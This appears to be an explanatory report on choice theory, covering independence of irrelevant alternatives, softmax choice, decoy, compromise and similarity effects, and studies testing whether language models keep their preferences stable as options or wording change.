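The other options appear only in Z, which cancels in the ratio of two options' probabilities. Economists call the softmax rule the multinomial logit model, and *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) treats it as equivalent to Luce's rule. An agent can add up any number of component values in its logits and still satisfy IIA, as long as neither the values nor their weights depend on the menu.

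### The red bus and the blue bus

The economist Gérard Debreu objected in 1960 that IIA gives the wrong answer when two options are nearly identical. Blavatskyy (2023) retells the objection as a choice between a car and buses of two colours. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a red bus, and the city adds a blue bus that differs only in colour. With equal logits, softmax gives each option a probability of one third, so the commuter drives less often just because a bus comes in a second colour. It seems more plausible that the commuter would still drive half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time. The odds of the car over the red bus would then rise from 1:1 to 2:1, which violates IIA.

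This is a practical problem for transport planners, who use the logit model that Daniel McFadden developed. A planner who assumed equal logits would predict that a third of drivers switch to the blue bus.

Words can be near-copies too. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) considers the messages "dog", "cat" and "feline" as guesses at someone's favourite pet. If "dog" and "cat" are equally likely when they are the only options, a logit model gives each of the three messages a probability of one third. The paper's alternative, a "dichotomy" model, keeps "dog" at one half and gives "cat" and "feline" one quarter each.

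### Adding values up or taking turns

An agent produces the more plausible bus pattern if different values determine its choice on different days. Suppose one value determines the commuter's choice on half of all days, and on those days the commuter always takes the car. On the other days, another value determines the choice, and the commuter takes any available bus at random. With two buses available, the probabilities are one half for the car and one quarter for each bus.

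The robot could add speed and safety with equal weights, or it could toss a coin before each trip to decide whether to score the routes by speed alone or safety alone. Its average weight on speed is 0.5 in both cases. The table shows its softmax choices when the dispatcher adds B2, an exact copy of B, or M, the route that scores 7 on both speed and safety.

| Menu | Values added up | Values taking turns |
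|---|---|---|
| A, B | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
| A, B, B2 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 50%, 25%, 25% |
| A, M, B | 33%, 33%, 33% | 48%, 5%, 48% |

The two robots' choices are indistinguishable when only A and B are available, but they differ when either the copy or the middle route, M, is added. M does well when speed and safety count together, but it is never the best route on speed alone or safety alone.

Adding a route never makes either robot more likely to take one that was already available. This condition is called regularity. Softmax with fixed logits satisfies it because a new option adds a positive term to Z, which lowers the probability of every existing option. Turn-taking satisfies it because a new option lowers those probabilities under each value, and therefore lowers their average, provided the coin's odds don't depend on which options are available.

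Both robots are random utility models, in which an agent draws a random score for each option and chooses the option with the highest score. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) notes that all such models obey regularity. A new option can win some of the draws, but it can't make an old option win a draw it would otherwise have lost. According to *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025), the logit model is the only random utility model that also satisfies IIA.

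A violation of regularity therefore counts against both robots. Menu-dependent weights can produce such a violation. Suppose the dispatcher adds route D at (3, 9), which is slower and riskier than B. If the weight on speed stays at 0.5, D lowers B's probability from 50% to 42%. But if adding D reduces that weight to 0.4, B's probability rises to 60%. This is an attraction effect, in which adding a clearly inferior version of an option makes people or machines choose the original more often.

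Adding an option could change the component values as well as their weights. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) compares two models of the attraction effect. The first satisfies regularity for any given set of attributes, so it can produce the effect only if the attributes that matter change with the menu. The second keeps the attributes fixed but uses each option's rank on them, and the decoy changes those ranks. In this report's terms, the second model's component values depend on the menu, even if their weights don't.

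Violations of IIA are weaker evidence, because they can appear when nothing depends on the menu. Suppose the robot's weight on speed is 0.7 on dry roads and 0.4 on ice, and an observer pools equal numbers of trips from both. Adding the copy of B doesn't change the odds of A over B in either road condition, but the pooled odds rise from 1.35 to 1.91. This happens because the copy takes a larger share of trips on ice, where the robot prefers B, so more of the remaining trips are on dry roads, where it prefers A. Pooling can't create a violation of regularity if the mix of road conditions is the same for both menus.

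### When the menu is part of the input

An engineer can remove an option from a network's menu by deleting its logit before applying softmax, which leaves the odds between the other options unchanged. The engineer can also delete the option from the prompt and run the network again. The attention heads then have different tokens to attend to, so any of the remaining logits can change.

*ResLogit*, a neural choice model from 2019, is designed to make such changes. It adds a correction to each option's logit that depends on the scores of all the options. In its bus example, the car and both buses start with a score of 1, but the correction lowers each bus's logit by about 0.69 and the car's by much less. The resulting probabilities are 0.468 for the car and 0.265 for each bus, close to one half and one quarter.

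The general form is McFadden's universal logit model, which applies softmax to a score u(a, S) that can depend on the whole menu S. *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this model can fit any choice probabilities, since u(a, S) can be the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes a from S. The model is therefore as uninformative as giving every option-context pair its own utility, unless something limits how the scores vary.

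Zhang and colleagues limit them by splitting each score into parts:

u(a, S) = base score of a + sum of the effects of each other option on a + sum of the effects of each pair of other options on a + …

If only the base scores are nonzero, the model is ordinary softmax and satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). A decoy that makes a better option more attractive has a positive effect on that option, while a close substitute has a negative effect on the option it resembles. If an option gains from being in the middle, the two extreme options have a positive joint effect on it. Only differences between these effects can be recovered from choices, because raising all the scores equally doesn't change the softmax probabilities.

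Changing weights are a special case of this. Suppose adding M lowers the robot's weight on speed from 0.7 to 0.4. M's effect on any other route is −0.3 × (speed score − safety score), which is −1.8 for A and +1.8 for B. A route that scored 6 on both would not be affected. In general, an added option could affect each route by an unrelated amount, so an observer could refute the changing-weights account by finding effects that don't fit this formula.

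*DeepHalo* is a neural network that learns the effects from data. It turns each option's features into a vector and averages the vectors across the menu. Then, to each option's vector, it adds a term that combines this average with the option's own features. One layer captures the effects of single options, and each further layer can capture the joint effects of one more option. A designer can therefore limit the complexity of the effects by choosing the number of layers.

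Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with made-up market shares for four soft drinks. Half the shoppers want a cola when colas and non-colas are both available, and those who do almost always take Pepsi over Coke. Coke and 7-Up split the market evenly when they are the only options, but adding Pepsi reduces Coke to 1% and leaves 7-Up at 50%. The fitted network correctly lowers Coke's score relative to 7-Up's when Pepsi is added. But these shares could equally come from shoppers with fixed tastes, some of whom want cola and some of whom don't, so a menu effect in the model need not mean that any shopper's tastes change with the menu.

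The same doubt applies to *DeepHalo*'s results on real choices. On London travel data, plain multinomial logit gave the options people actually chose a geometric mean probability of 42% over held-out trips. A network built to represent random utility models, without menu effects, reached 51%, and *DeepHalo* reached 53%. Most of the improvement over plain logit therefore didn't require letting the menu change any scores. On a smaller set of shopping trips around San Francisco, *DeepHalo* fitted the data almost as well when limited to the effects of single options and pairs as when allowed every combination.

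### Twelve language models choose portfolios

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested whether language models keep their odds when options are added. They asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. Buchanan and Foster read the logits directly for the seven models with public parameters, and mostly estimated the probabilities from repeated answers for the five commercial models.

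Within a single prompt, softmax guarantees IIA, so only a comparison between prompts can test it. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than either of the original two, and measured how much the odds between those two changed. They scored the change as

IIA index = 2 / (1 + exp(|change in log-odds|))

The index equals 1 if the odds stay the same and approaches 0 as the change grows. It equals 0.5 when the odds triple or fall to a third of their original value.

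They tested for position bias separately, by offering the same portfolio as both option A and option B. A model without this bias would choose each letter half the time and score 1, while a model that always chose the same letter would score 0. For the other tests, they showed every pair in both orders and combined the results so that a constant preference for one position cancelled out. They made a similar correction for the menus of three.

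| Model | Position | Transitivity | IIA | Change in odds implied by the IIA index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 1.2 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 | 1.5 times |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 3 times |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 | 5 times |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 | 6 times |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 | 15 times |

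All twelve models always favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both. Transitivity was at least 0.957 in every model except Claude 4.5 Haiku, which scored 0.857. The models therefore ranked portfolios consistently across pairs, but the strength of their preferences changed when an irrelevant portfolio was added to the menu.

This is still compatible with a fixed utility function if the extra portfolio only makes the models more or less decisive. The test compares only one gap, so it can't distinguish a change in decisiveness from a change in the weights on return and risk.

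The IIA index also partly reflects how decisive a model is. Llama 3.1 (8B) had the best score and the weakest response to returns, while Gemma 4 had the worst score and the strongest response. When Buchanan and Foster trained three versions of Llama to have the same attitude to risk but increasingly large logits, the index fell from 0.948 to 0.496. For the commercial models, random variation in the sampled answers also lowers the index, because any apparent change in the odds, in either direction, counts as a violation.

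In Buchanan and Foster's scores for the twelve models, the correlation between sensitivity to position and sensitivity to the menu is only about 0.24, which gives little support to their suggestion that the two are closely related. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite always chose the same position when the options were identical but kept its odds fairly stable, while Gemma 2 did nearly the reverse.

Position mattered most in close decisions. Among the models with public parameters, it determined the choice in none of the pairs where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It determined 14% of choices between a higher return and a lower risk, and 42% when the two portfolios had about equal utility for the model. Asking four of the models to reason first increased the bias in three and reversed its direction in the fourth.

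The direction of the order effect also depends on the task. Six of the seven models with public parameters tended to choose the first portfolio. But in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), where AI agents chose one of three products to buy, listing a product first lowered its chance of being chosen by 16 to 37 percentage points in all six models tested. An experimenter who always lists a new option last could therefore mistake an effect of order for an effect of adding the option.

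Training can make a transformer's odds more stable, bringing it closer to IIA. Buchanan and Foster first trained Llama 3.1 (8B) to have a particular level of risk aversion, which gave an IIA index of 0.587. Penalising several kinds of inconsistency as well, including changes in the odds when a third portfolio was listed, raised the index to 0.800.

### Adding labels in Jev

In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) separated the effects of order, menu and random variation more carefully. They tested Jev, a commercial model that takes a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option. The tasks were to classify banking requests, other requests to a digital assistant, and news stories. Rajput and colleagues fixed their hypotheses and analysis before making the 299,463 calls to the model.

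For each text, the experiment measured the odds between the correct label and the strongest wrong label, first with only those two options and then with a third label added. Repeated calls provided an estimate of how much the odds varied by chance, and the order of the two original labels was balanced. The main analysis used 647 texts for which both labels had a real chance of being chosen.

Every kind of added label changed the odds more than chance would. After correcting for random variation, the researchers found that the odds typically changed by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7 in the two sets of requests. Even a label from an unrelated subject, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, changed the odds by a factor of more than 1.2. The effect remained when the researchers replaced the options' names with neutral ones and moved the labels into the descriptions.

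They also ran a version of the bus test by adding a paraphrase of the wrong label. The correct label's average probability fell only from 0.656 to 0.640, whereas fixed logits would have reduced it to about 0.49. The paraphrase therefore took its share almost entirely from the original wrong label, as the blue bus takes passengers from the red one. But it received about a third of the two wrong labels' combined probability, rather than half. Jev's behaviour was closer to the turn-taking pattern than to Luce's, but fitted neither exactly.

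The effect of changing the menu depended on the order of the options. The paraphrase shifted the log-odds towards the correct label by 0.36 when it came last and by 0.57 when it came first. For unrelated labels, the average shift was small in every position.

Longer lists of options changed the odds more. With 255 options, most of them from unrelated subjects, the odds between the two original labels typically changed by a factor of 2.8. But asking unrelated questions in the same call had almost no effect, so the changes came from the list of options, not from extra text in general.

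Rajput and colleagues nearly eliminated the menu effect by asking a separate yes/no question about each label. But picking the label with the highest "yes" probability was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than having Jev choose from the list. A different model that scored each label independently also kept its odds almost constant, but its accuracy fell faster than Jev's as the list grew. Reading the options together can therefore help a model, for example by indicating which distinctions matter.

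Jev's behaviour is also weaker evidence about values because each question had a correct answer, so a new label may change what the model infers about the question without changing any preference. The study didn't test regularity either.

### Decoys and digital twins

Experiments on the attraction effect test regularity directly. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto introduced the standard design in 1982, and *Instructed to Bias* (2023) adapted it for language models. The experimenter offers two comparable products, then adds a decoy that is worse than one of them, the target, in every respect, but at least as good as the other in some respect. If more people choose the target when the decoy is present, no mixture of people with fixed preferences can explain the increase.

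In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave this test to 501 people and a "digital twin" of each one. Each twin was GPT-4.1, a language model, prompted with that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. Each person and twin made three choices among printers, televisions or phone plans that differed in price and quality. One choice had two options, one had an attraction decoy, and one had a third option that put the target in the middle, to test for a compromise effect. The researchers wrote new product descriptions because a model might reproduce a famous experiment's result from its training data.

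The people showed the attraction effect, but the twins' estimated effect was negative and not statistically significant. The people showed no compromise effect overall, although those who took longer over their choices did show one. The twins showed a significant effect in the opposite direction, choosing the target less often when it was in the middle.

The twins' result doesn't show that they obey regularity. They chose the target much more often than people did across all three tasks, which left less room for a decoy to increase the target's share. A negative compromise effect is also consistent with regularity, since any new option may take choices from the target. The test also can't show whether the twins satisfied IIA, because their odds between the original products could have changed without the target's share rising.

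## How do models of human attention explain decoy and compromise effects?

Fixed scores can't explain the attraction effect, in which adding a decoy makes people more likely to choose an option that is better than the decoy. A common explanation is that the decoy changes how much people attend to each attribute, and so how much weight each attribute has in their decision. But this explanation predicts nothing without a rule for how the menu changes the weights, and the rules researchers have proposed give conflicting predictions even in a simple case.

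### Three effects of adding an option

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera film and televisions, each described by two numbers. For example, one six-pack of beer cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50, and another cost $2.60 and was rated 70. A decoy might cost $1.80 and be rated 40. It was clearly worse than the first beer, the target, but not clearly worse than the second, because the second cost more.

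Adding a decoy raised the target's share by 9.2 percentage points on average, although students chose the decoy itself only about 2% of the time. One car's share rose from 44% to 66%. The effect was much smaller when each student chose both with and without a decoy, two weeks apart. The target's share was then 56% with a decoy and 53% without one. Huber and colleagues suspected that many of these students had simply repeated their earlier choices.

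Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, replicated the attraction effect and introduced the compromise effect. In one task, students chose between calculators, and those with more functions had a higher risk of needing repair. When the calculator with 16 functions was at one end of a menu of three, 26% chose it, but 48% chose it when it was in the middle. Across 11 such comparisons, being in the middle raised an option's share by an average of 17.5 percentage points.

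Some of Simonson's menus listed a third option as unavailable. A 12-hour battery got 66% of choices when an unavailable battery made it the middle option, and 40% when it was not in the middle. The students could choose between the same two batteries both times, so the difference can't come from a new option taking choices from the one it most resembles.

The psychologist Amos Tversky had described the similarity effect in 1972: a new option tends to take more choices from similar options than from dissimilar ones, as the blue bus does from the red bus. Tversky explained this with his theory of elimination by aspects. In the description that Kohli and Jedidi quote, the chooser picks an aspect with probability proportional to its weight, eliminates every option that lacks it, and repeats this until one option is left.

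If the robot's two aspects, "fast" and "safe", have equal weights, this works like tossing a coin between speed and safety, so a copy of route B takes choices only from B. If the target has every aspect that the decoy has, the decoy gains nothing from this process, but neither does the target.

*An Illustrated Guide to Context Effects*, by Davis-Stober, Marley and colleagues, shows that the similarity and compromise effects violate IIA but are compatible with random utility. Of the three effects, only the attraction effect, in its original form, also violates regularity, which random utility requires. Such violations may be uncommon in individuals. The paper cites an experiment in which only four of 141 people gave strong evidence against random utility.

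### When the effects shrink or reverse

The attraction effect is much less reliable when people see or taste the options instead of reading numbers. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) reports 38 studies, including attempts to replicate earlier ones. The effect appeared in four of the five cases that presented the options in a table of numbers, but no significant effect appeared in any of the 27 studies where people could experience at least one attribute directly, for example by tasting a drink or looking at a photograph. In one of those 27, a bottled water's share fell from 70% to 52% when the researchers added another spring water with an off-putting name.

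Frederick and colleagues also varied how they presented the same options. When they gave televisions a numerical rating for picture quality, a decoy raised the target's share from 33% to 57%. When they showed sample pictures instead, the target's share fell from 53% to 35% with a decoy, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. In a gambling task, a decoy raised the target's share from 21% to 37% when the odds were printed as percentages, but made almost no difference when the odds were shown as the shaded part of a wheel.

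Frederick and colleagues got less clear results when they repeated the television study with about 4,000 web users. Pictures again produced no attraction effect. With numbers instead of pictures, the target's raw share was 29% without the decoy and 28% with it, and the effect appeared only after they corrected for people who seemed to be answering at random.

*Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) notes that the attraction effect is also large when graphs represent the numbers, so pictures don't always remove it. Trueblood et al. (2013), in *Not Just for Consumers*, found an attraction effect in judgements about what people see, but Frederick and colleagues could not replicate it. The layout of the options may partly explain the different results. Spektor, Bhatia and Gluth, in *The elusiveness of context effects in decision making*, review experiments in which people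 try to pick the largest rectangle. The attraction effect appeared when the rectangles were close together in a horizontal line, and reversed when they formed a triangle.

Layout also matters in tables of numbers. Spektor and colleagues report that when each option had its own row, people showed attraction and compromise effects but a reversed similarity effect. When each option had its own column, the similarity effect appeared, the attraction effect was weak and the compromise effect reversed. In product displays, by contrast, decoys work better when products are side by side than when they are stacked vertically, according to the American Marketing Association's *Horizontal Product Displays Make the Decoy Effect More Powerful*. Numerical ratings or prompts to compare features can restore the effect in a vertical layout. The decoy effect seems to depend on how easily people can see that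 the target beats the decoy, which a rule based only on the options' attributes would leave out.

### How the menu could set the weights

Suppose the dispatcher offers the robot a decoy, route D, with a speed score of 9 and a safety score of 2. Route A (10, 4) beats D on both counts, but route B (4, 10) beats it only on safety. With equal weights, A and B both score 7 and D scores 5.5.

Huber and colleagues suggested that a decoy could work by widening the range of an attribute. Without D, speed and safety both range from 4 to 10, a spread of 6 points. Adding D widens the safety range to 8 points and leaves the speed range unchanged. A's 6-point disadvantage in safety may then look smaller, which would help A.

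Economists have developed this idea into a theory of relative thinking, in which an attribute counts for less when its range is wider. If weights are inversely proportional to range, the scores are

A: 10/6 + 4/8 = 2.17

B: 4/6 + 10/8 = 1.92

The decoy therefore puts A ahead. But focusing theory, which Botond Kőszegi and Adam Szeidl proposed, assumes that people pay more attention to attributes with a wider range. If weights are proportional to range, the scores are

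A: 6 × 10 + 8 × 4 = 92

B: 6 × 4 + 8 × 10 = 104

Now the same decoy puts B ahead. Exact proportionality isn't needed for these results, because A and B tie when the weights are equal. Any rule that gives less weight to the attribute with the wider range therefore favours A, and any rule that gives it more weight favours B. If we rescale the weights to sum to one, the weight on speed is 0.57 under the first rule and 0.43 under the second. Adding D raises the softmax probability of choosing A from 50% to 60% under the first rule and lowers it to 28% under the second.

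Salience theory sets the weights separately for each option. An option's salient attribute is the one whose score stands out most from the menu's average, and the theory discounts the others. This is commonly measured by dividing the distance between the score and the average by their sum. With D on the menu, average speed is 7.67 and average safety is 5.33. Safety stands out slightly more than speed for A (0.143 to 0.132), and speed stands out slightly more than safety for B (0.314 to 0.304). Each route's weaker attribute is salient, as it was without D, so A and B still tie. Salience theory can produce attraction and compromise effects on other menus, but its weights differ between options in the same context, which the weights w_i(x) don't allow.

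Another approach, divisive normalisation, divides each value by a total that includes its rivals. Researchers borrowed it from models of how nerve cells respond. If we divide each route's speed by the total speed on the menu, and do the same for safety, B ranks first. D adds 9 points to the total for speed but only 2 to the total for safety, so it shrinks A's speed advantage more than B's safety advantage. A variant that compares each route with one rival at a time, divides its score by the pair's total, and adds up the results puts A slightly ahead.

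The table shows the scores when A, B and D are on the menu. Without D, A and B tie under every rule.

| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 7 | 7 | Neither |
| Weights inversely proportional to range | 2.17 | 1.92 | A |
| Weights proportional to range | 92 | 104 | B |
| Salience, with a 30% discount on the less salient attribute | 11 | 11 | Neither |
| Scores divided by the attribute's total | 0.68 | 0.80 | B |
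| Scores divided by the total for one pair at a time | 2.19 | 2.14 | A |

Data on real decoys only partly support relative thinking. In Huber and colleagues' experiment, decoys that widened the range of the target's weaker attribute raised the target's share by 13 points. Decoys that fell within the existing ranges raised it by only 4 points, which was not statistically significant. Relative thinking predicts this difference, but it also predicts that decoys that widened the range further would have a larger effect, which the experiment did not find.

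Huber and colleagues also considered explanations that don't involve weights, such as people counting how many comparisons each option wins. Without D, A wins on speed and B wins on safety, so each has one win. With D on the menu, A also beats D on both attributes, while B beats it only on safety, so A leads by three wins to two.

Simonson argued that people look for reasons to justify their choice, and that being better than the decoy is a good reason to choose an option. To test this, he told some students that their class would evaluate their decisions. The attraction effect was stronger in this group, as the explanation predicts, but the compromise effect was about the same.

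### Why compromise needs a different explanation

Range-based weights can't explain Simonson's calculator results. The five calculators had 8, 16, 24, 32 and 40 functions, with repair risks of 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% and 9%. Each menu contained three neighbouring calculators, so the ranges were always 16 functions and 4 percentage points, and weights that depended only on the ranges would have been the same on every menu.

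More generally, a weighted sum can never make the middle calculator the clear favourite if every extra function counts equally and so does every extra point of risk. The calculator is then in the same position as the robot's route M. Softmax gives such an option at most one third of choices, and a mixture of people with different weights can't give it more. But the three middle calculators got 48%, 45% and 40% of choices.

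Diminishing returns could explain these high shares without context-dependence, since someone might care a lot about having 16 functions instead of 8 but little about having 40 instead of 32. A bargain between the two attributes could also favour the middle option. But with diminishing returns alone, a softmax agent's odds between two calculators would not depend on the third. When students chose among calculators with 16, 24 and 32 functions, 26% chose 16 and 45% chose 24. When a calculator with 8 functions replaced the one with 32, 48% chose 16 and at most 47% chose 24. Differences in taste between students could still explain this change, because the compromise effect is compatible with random utility.

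Range-based weights also don't produce the similarity effect. Adding an exact copy of B leaves both ranges unchanged, so with equal weights the copy takes as many choices from A as from B.

### Attention that moves during a decision

Decision field theory can produce all three effects without letting the menu change the average weights. It treats a decision as a process in which attention moves back and forth between attributes while evidence builds up for each option. The version for menus of three or more options, which Robert Roe, Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 2001, works as follows:

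1. At each moment, the chooser attends to one attribute, picked at random.
2. The chooser compares each option's score on that attribute with the average of the other options' scores.
3. The result is added to a running total for that option, which also fades slightly over time.
4. Each option's total is reduced by a fraction of its rivals' totals. This fraction is larger for rivals with similar attributes.
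5. The chooser takes the first option whose total reaches a threshold, or the one with the highest total when time runs out.

With A, B and D on the menu, the comparisons in the second step are:

| Attention on | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | +3.5 | −5.5 | +2.0 |
| Safety | −2.0 | +7.0 | −5.0 |
| Average, with equal attention | +0.75 | +0.75 | −1.5 |

A and B gain evidence at the same average rate, while D's total tends to become negative. D is much more similar to A than to B, so the fourth step mostly affects A. Subtracting a fraction of D's negative total raises A's total, which is how the theory produces the attraction effect. For example, if the fraction is 0.1 and D's total has fallen to −10, A gains 1 point at the next step.

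Shifts in attention cause the similarity effect. Preferences for B and a copy of B rise together when the chooser attends to safety and fall together when the chooser attends to speed. B and its copy therefore split the decisions in which safety got more attention, while the chooser picks A in most of the others.

To explain the compromise effect, suppose the menu contains A, B and the middle route M (7, 7). M is closer to A and B than they are to each other, so it competes strongly with both. A high total for M pushes the totals of A and B down together, and a low one lets them rise together. This favours M, because A and B split the decisions in which M falls behind, while M takes all of those in which it leads.

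The chance of attending to speed is the same on every menu, so the long-run weights are fixed. The menu affects the choice through comparison and competition instead. A decoy effect alone therefore does not show that an agent's weights depend on the menu, even if attention is part of the explanation.

Some evidence on timing fits the theory, in which competition between options takes time to build up. Spektor and colleagues report that attraction and compromise effects grow stronger when experimenters give people more time to decide. But the similarity effect appears even with a deadline of a quarter of a second. When people decide at their own pace, it appears in their fast decisions and reverses in their slow ones. The effects of layout are harder to explain, because the theory treats tables that list options in rows the same as tables that list them in columns. Spektor and colleagues conclude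 that a better theory must explain how people represent the options before comparing them.

### The dispute over distractors

Divisive normalisation can also apply to an option's whole value instead of to each attribute. Suppose the robot's weight on speed is 0.7, so A is worth 8.2 and B is worth 5.8, and each route's logit is 20 times its value divided by the total value of all the routes. If a third route is worth 2, the total is 16 and A's logit is 3 higher than B's, which gives odds of about 20 to 1 for A over B. If the third route is worth 5, the gap shrinks to about 2.5 and the odds fall to about 12.5 to 1.

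A better distractor therefore makes the robot less likely to prefer the better of the other two routes. But this rule changes only how decisive the robot is, so it is compatible with a fixed utility function. It can't explain why a decoy would make someone prefer A to B.

Researchers have tested this prediction by asking people how much they valued various snacks, then having them choose among three. In the original study, people chose the snack they valued most less often when they placed a higher value on the worst one. Spektor and colleagues report that an attempt to replicate this failed, that a similar experiment found the opposite effect, and that the debate continues. They doubt that the overall values of options reliably produce context effects of this kind.

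### New rules for attention

*A Cognitive Theory of Reasoning and Choice* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2026) proposes that context can also set the weights through past problems. The chooser finds the category of past problems that best fits the current one, then attends to whatever mattered in that category. A jam in a plain jar on a supermarket shelf looks like a "buying" problem, which draws attention to the price. The same jam in a fancy jar on a wooden tasting board looks like a "consuming" problem, which draws attention to its quality.

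If there is no risk, the value of a jam with quality q and price p is

value = α_Q × q − α_M × η × p

leaving out a constant that is the same for every option. The number η is how much the chooser cares about money. It stays fixed, while the attention weights α_Q and α_M depend on the category. This is a weighted sum with fixed component values and changing weights.

A slight change in context can change the weights suddenly. Apart from a random term, the chooser picks the category with the highest product of familiarity and similarity to the current problem. Suppose the robot has a "hurry" category, with a familiarity of 3 and a weight on speed of 0.7, and a "hazard" category, with a familiarity of 2 and a weight on speed of 0.4. If the current problem has a similarity of 0.6 to "hurry" and 0.8 to "hazard", the robot picks "hurry", because its product is 1.8 and that of "hazard" is 1.6.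 If a picture of a snowflake in the message raises the similarity to "hazard" to 0.95, the product for "hazard" rises to 1.9, and the robot picks that category and switches from A to B. Two robots with the same values could also choose differently because they had solved different problems.

While the problem stays in one category, adding an option doesn't change the ranking of the others, so a decoy could reverse a ranking only by moving the problem into another category. A decoy can do this in the model because the context includes the options and the range of their qualities and prices. Bordalo and colleagues expect attention to jump between a few distinct patterns. Experimenters could distinguish these jumps from the smoother changes that range-based weights predict.

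*Attention-Entropy Random Utility* (Ghaderi, 2026) assumes instead that people prefer information that makes the decision easy. The model calculates softmax choice probabilities for every set of attributes that a chooser might attend to. Sets that clearly favour one option get more attention. The final choice probabilities are an average over all the sets, weighted by attention.

Suppose each attribute adds half its score to the robot's logits. When A, B and D are available, a robot that attends only to speed chooses A 60% of the time, D 37% and B 3%. One that attends only to safety chooses B 94% of the time. Because D is nearly as fast as A, adding it means that speed no longer singles out one route, so attention shifts to safety. This helps B, which is the opposite of an attraction effect. Ghaderi shows that the model can produce similarity and compromise effects, but only particular patterns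 of attraction, which evidently don't include this one.

In *A Random Rule Model* (Seror, 2026), the weights on simple decision rules change with the menu. Each rule recommends one option or abstains. Some rules compare the most extreme outcomes, for example, and others compare the most likely ones. Seror fitted a model with twelve such rules to thousands of choices between two lotteries. The model's mean squared prediction error was 0.0117, close to the 0.0114 of the best competing model and far below the 0.0222 of a neural network version of expected utility. As the trade-offs became more complex, the weight on rules based on regret fell, and the weight on rules based on salience or inattention rose.

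These results suggest that a small set of rules can predict choices well if their weights vary with the menu. They don't show whether the model can explain decoy effects, because every menu had only two options. The model's weights change with the menu, so it can violate regularity, unlike the robot that tosses a coin between speed and safety.

*Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* proves how much a simple additive rule can explain. On each attribute, the lowest option gets 1 point, the next gets 2, and so on. The rule multiplies these points by the attention given to that attribute and adds them up across attributes. The chance of choosing an option is proportional to its total. The chooser can also take nothing.

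For the robot, adding D reverses the ranking of A and B if attention to speed is less than attention to safety but more than half of it. For example, if attention is 0.4 for speed and 0.5 for safety, the robot chooses A 21.7% of the time and B 23.3% without D. With D, it chooses A 18.3% of the time and B 15.8%. Any decoy placed like D makes the robot choose A less often, whatever the levels of attention. The rule therefore reproduces the change in ranking, but not the rise in the target's own share that Huber and colleagues found.

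The same rule can't make the middle route, M, the most popular of A, M and B, because M beats A only if safety gets more attention than speed, and beats B only if the reverse is true. The paper concludes that the rule can't produce the compromise effect. But Simonson's definition requires only that M gain relative to an existing rival, which the rule allows. With the same levels of attention, adding A to a menu of M and B raises the odds of M over B from 0.93 to 0.95.

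### Can context-dependent weighting be efficient?

*Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making* (Konstantinos Tsetsos and colleagues, 2016) argues that weights that depend on rival options can improve decisions. In its experiments, people compared streams of rapidly changing values. At each moment, they seemed to give less weight to whichever option had the lower value, a policy the paper calls selective integration.

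Suppose one option has values of 6, 7 and 5 at three successive moments, and another has values of 5, 6 and 4. The totals are 18 and 15, a difference of 3. If the chooser halves the lower value each time, the second total falls to 7.5 and the difference grows to 10.5. Random noise that enters after this step, when the brain combines or compares the totals, is then less likely to reverse the decision. Halving the lower value doesn't protect against noise in the original values, because it exaggerates errors in them too.

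A drawback of selective integration is that preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three options have values of (3, 1, 2), (2, 3, 1) and (1, 2, 3) at three moments, so their totals are equal. If the chooser halves the lower value at each moment, the first option beats the second by 5.5 to 4.5, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. Tsetsos and colleagues found such cycles in a further experiment. They also found that people with more late noise relied more on selective integration, as expected if the policy helps compensate for noise.

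This argument depends on a limit to how far the chooser can amplify the totals. If there were no limit, the chooser could multiply both totals in the first example by 3.5, which would also increase the difference from 3 to 10.5 and protect equally well against late noise without creating cycles.

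## When does a change of task or wording reverse a preference?

If the dispatcher offers the delivery robot the same two routes every day and changes only the message, any systematic change in the robot's choice must come from the message. Weights that respond to wording can cause such a change, but only if the routes involve a trade-off and the weights move far enough. These conditions help to explain why language models keep their broad priorities across tasks but reorder many of the finer ones.

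### The tie point

Let d_i = v_i(a) − v_i(b) be option a's lead over option b on value i. In context x, its overall lead is

lead(x) = sum over i of w_i(x) × d_i

The preference reverses only if a's lead over b is positive in one context and negative in another. If a is at least as good as b on every value, no d_i is negative, so no non-negative weights can put b ahead. A reversal therefore requires each option to be better than the other on at least one value.

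Suppose there are two values, and a wins on the first by d while b wins on the second by e. Option a then leads whenever

w_1(x) / w_2(x) > e / d

The preference reverses when the ratio of the weights passes the tie point e / d, which depends only on the two options. Route A (10, 4) is 6 points faster than route B (4, 10) and 6 points less safe, so they tie when the ratio is 1, at w = 0.5. If w falls from 0.7 to 0.4, the robot switches to B. If w falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the robot becomes less likely to choose A but still prefers it.

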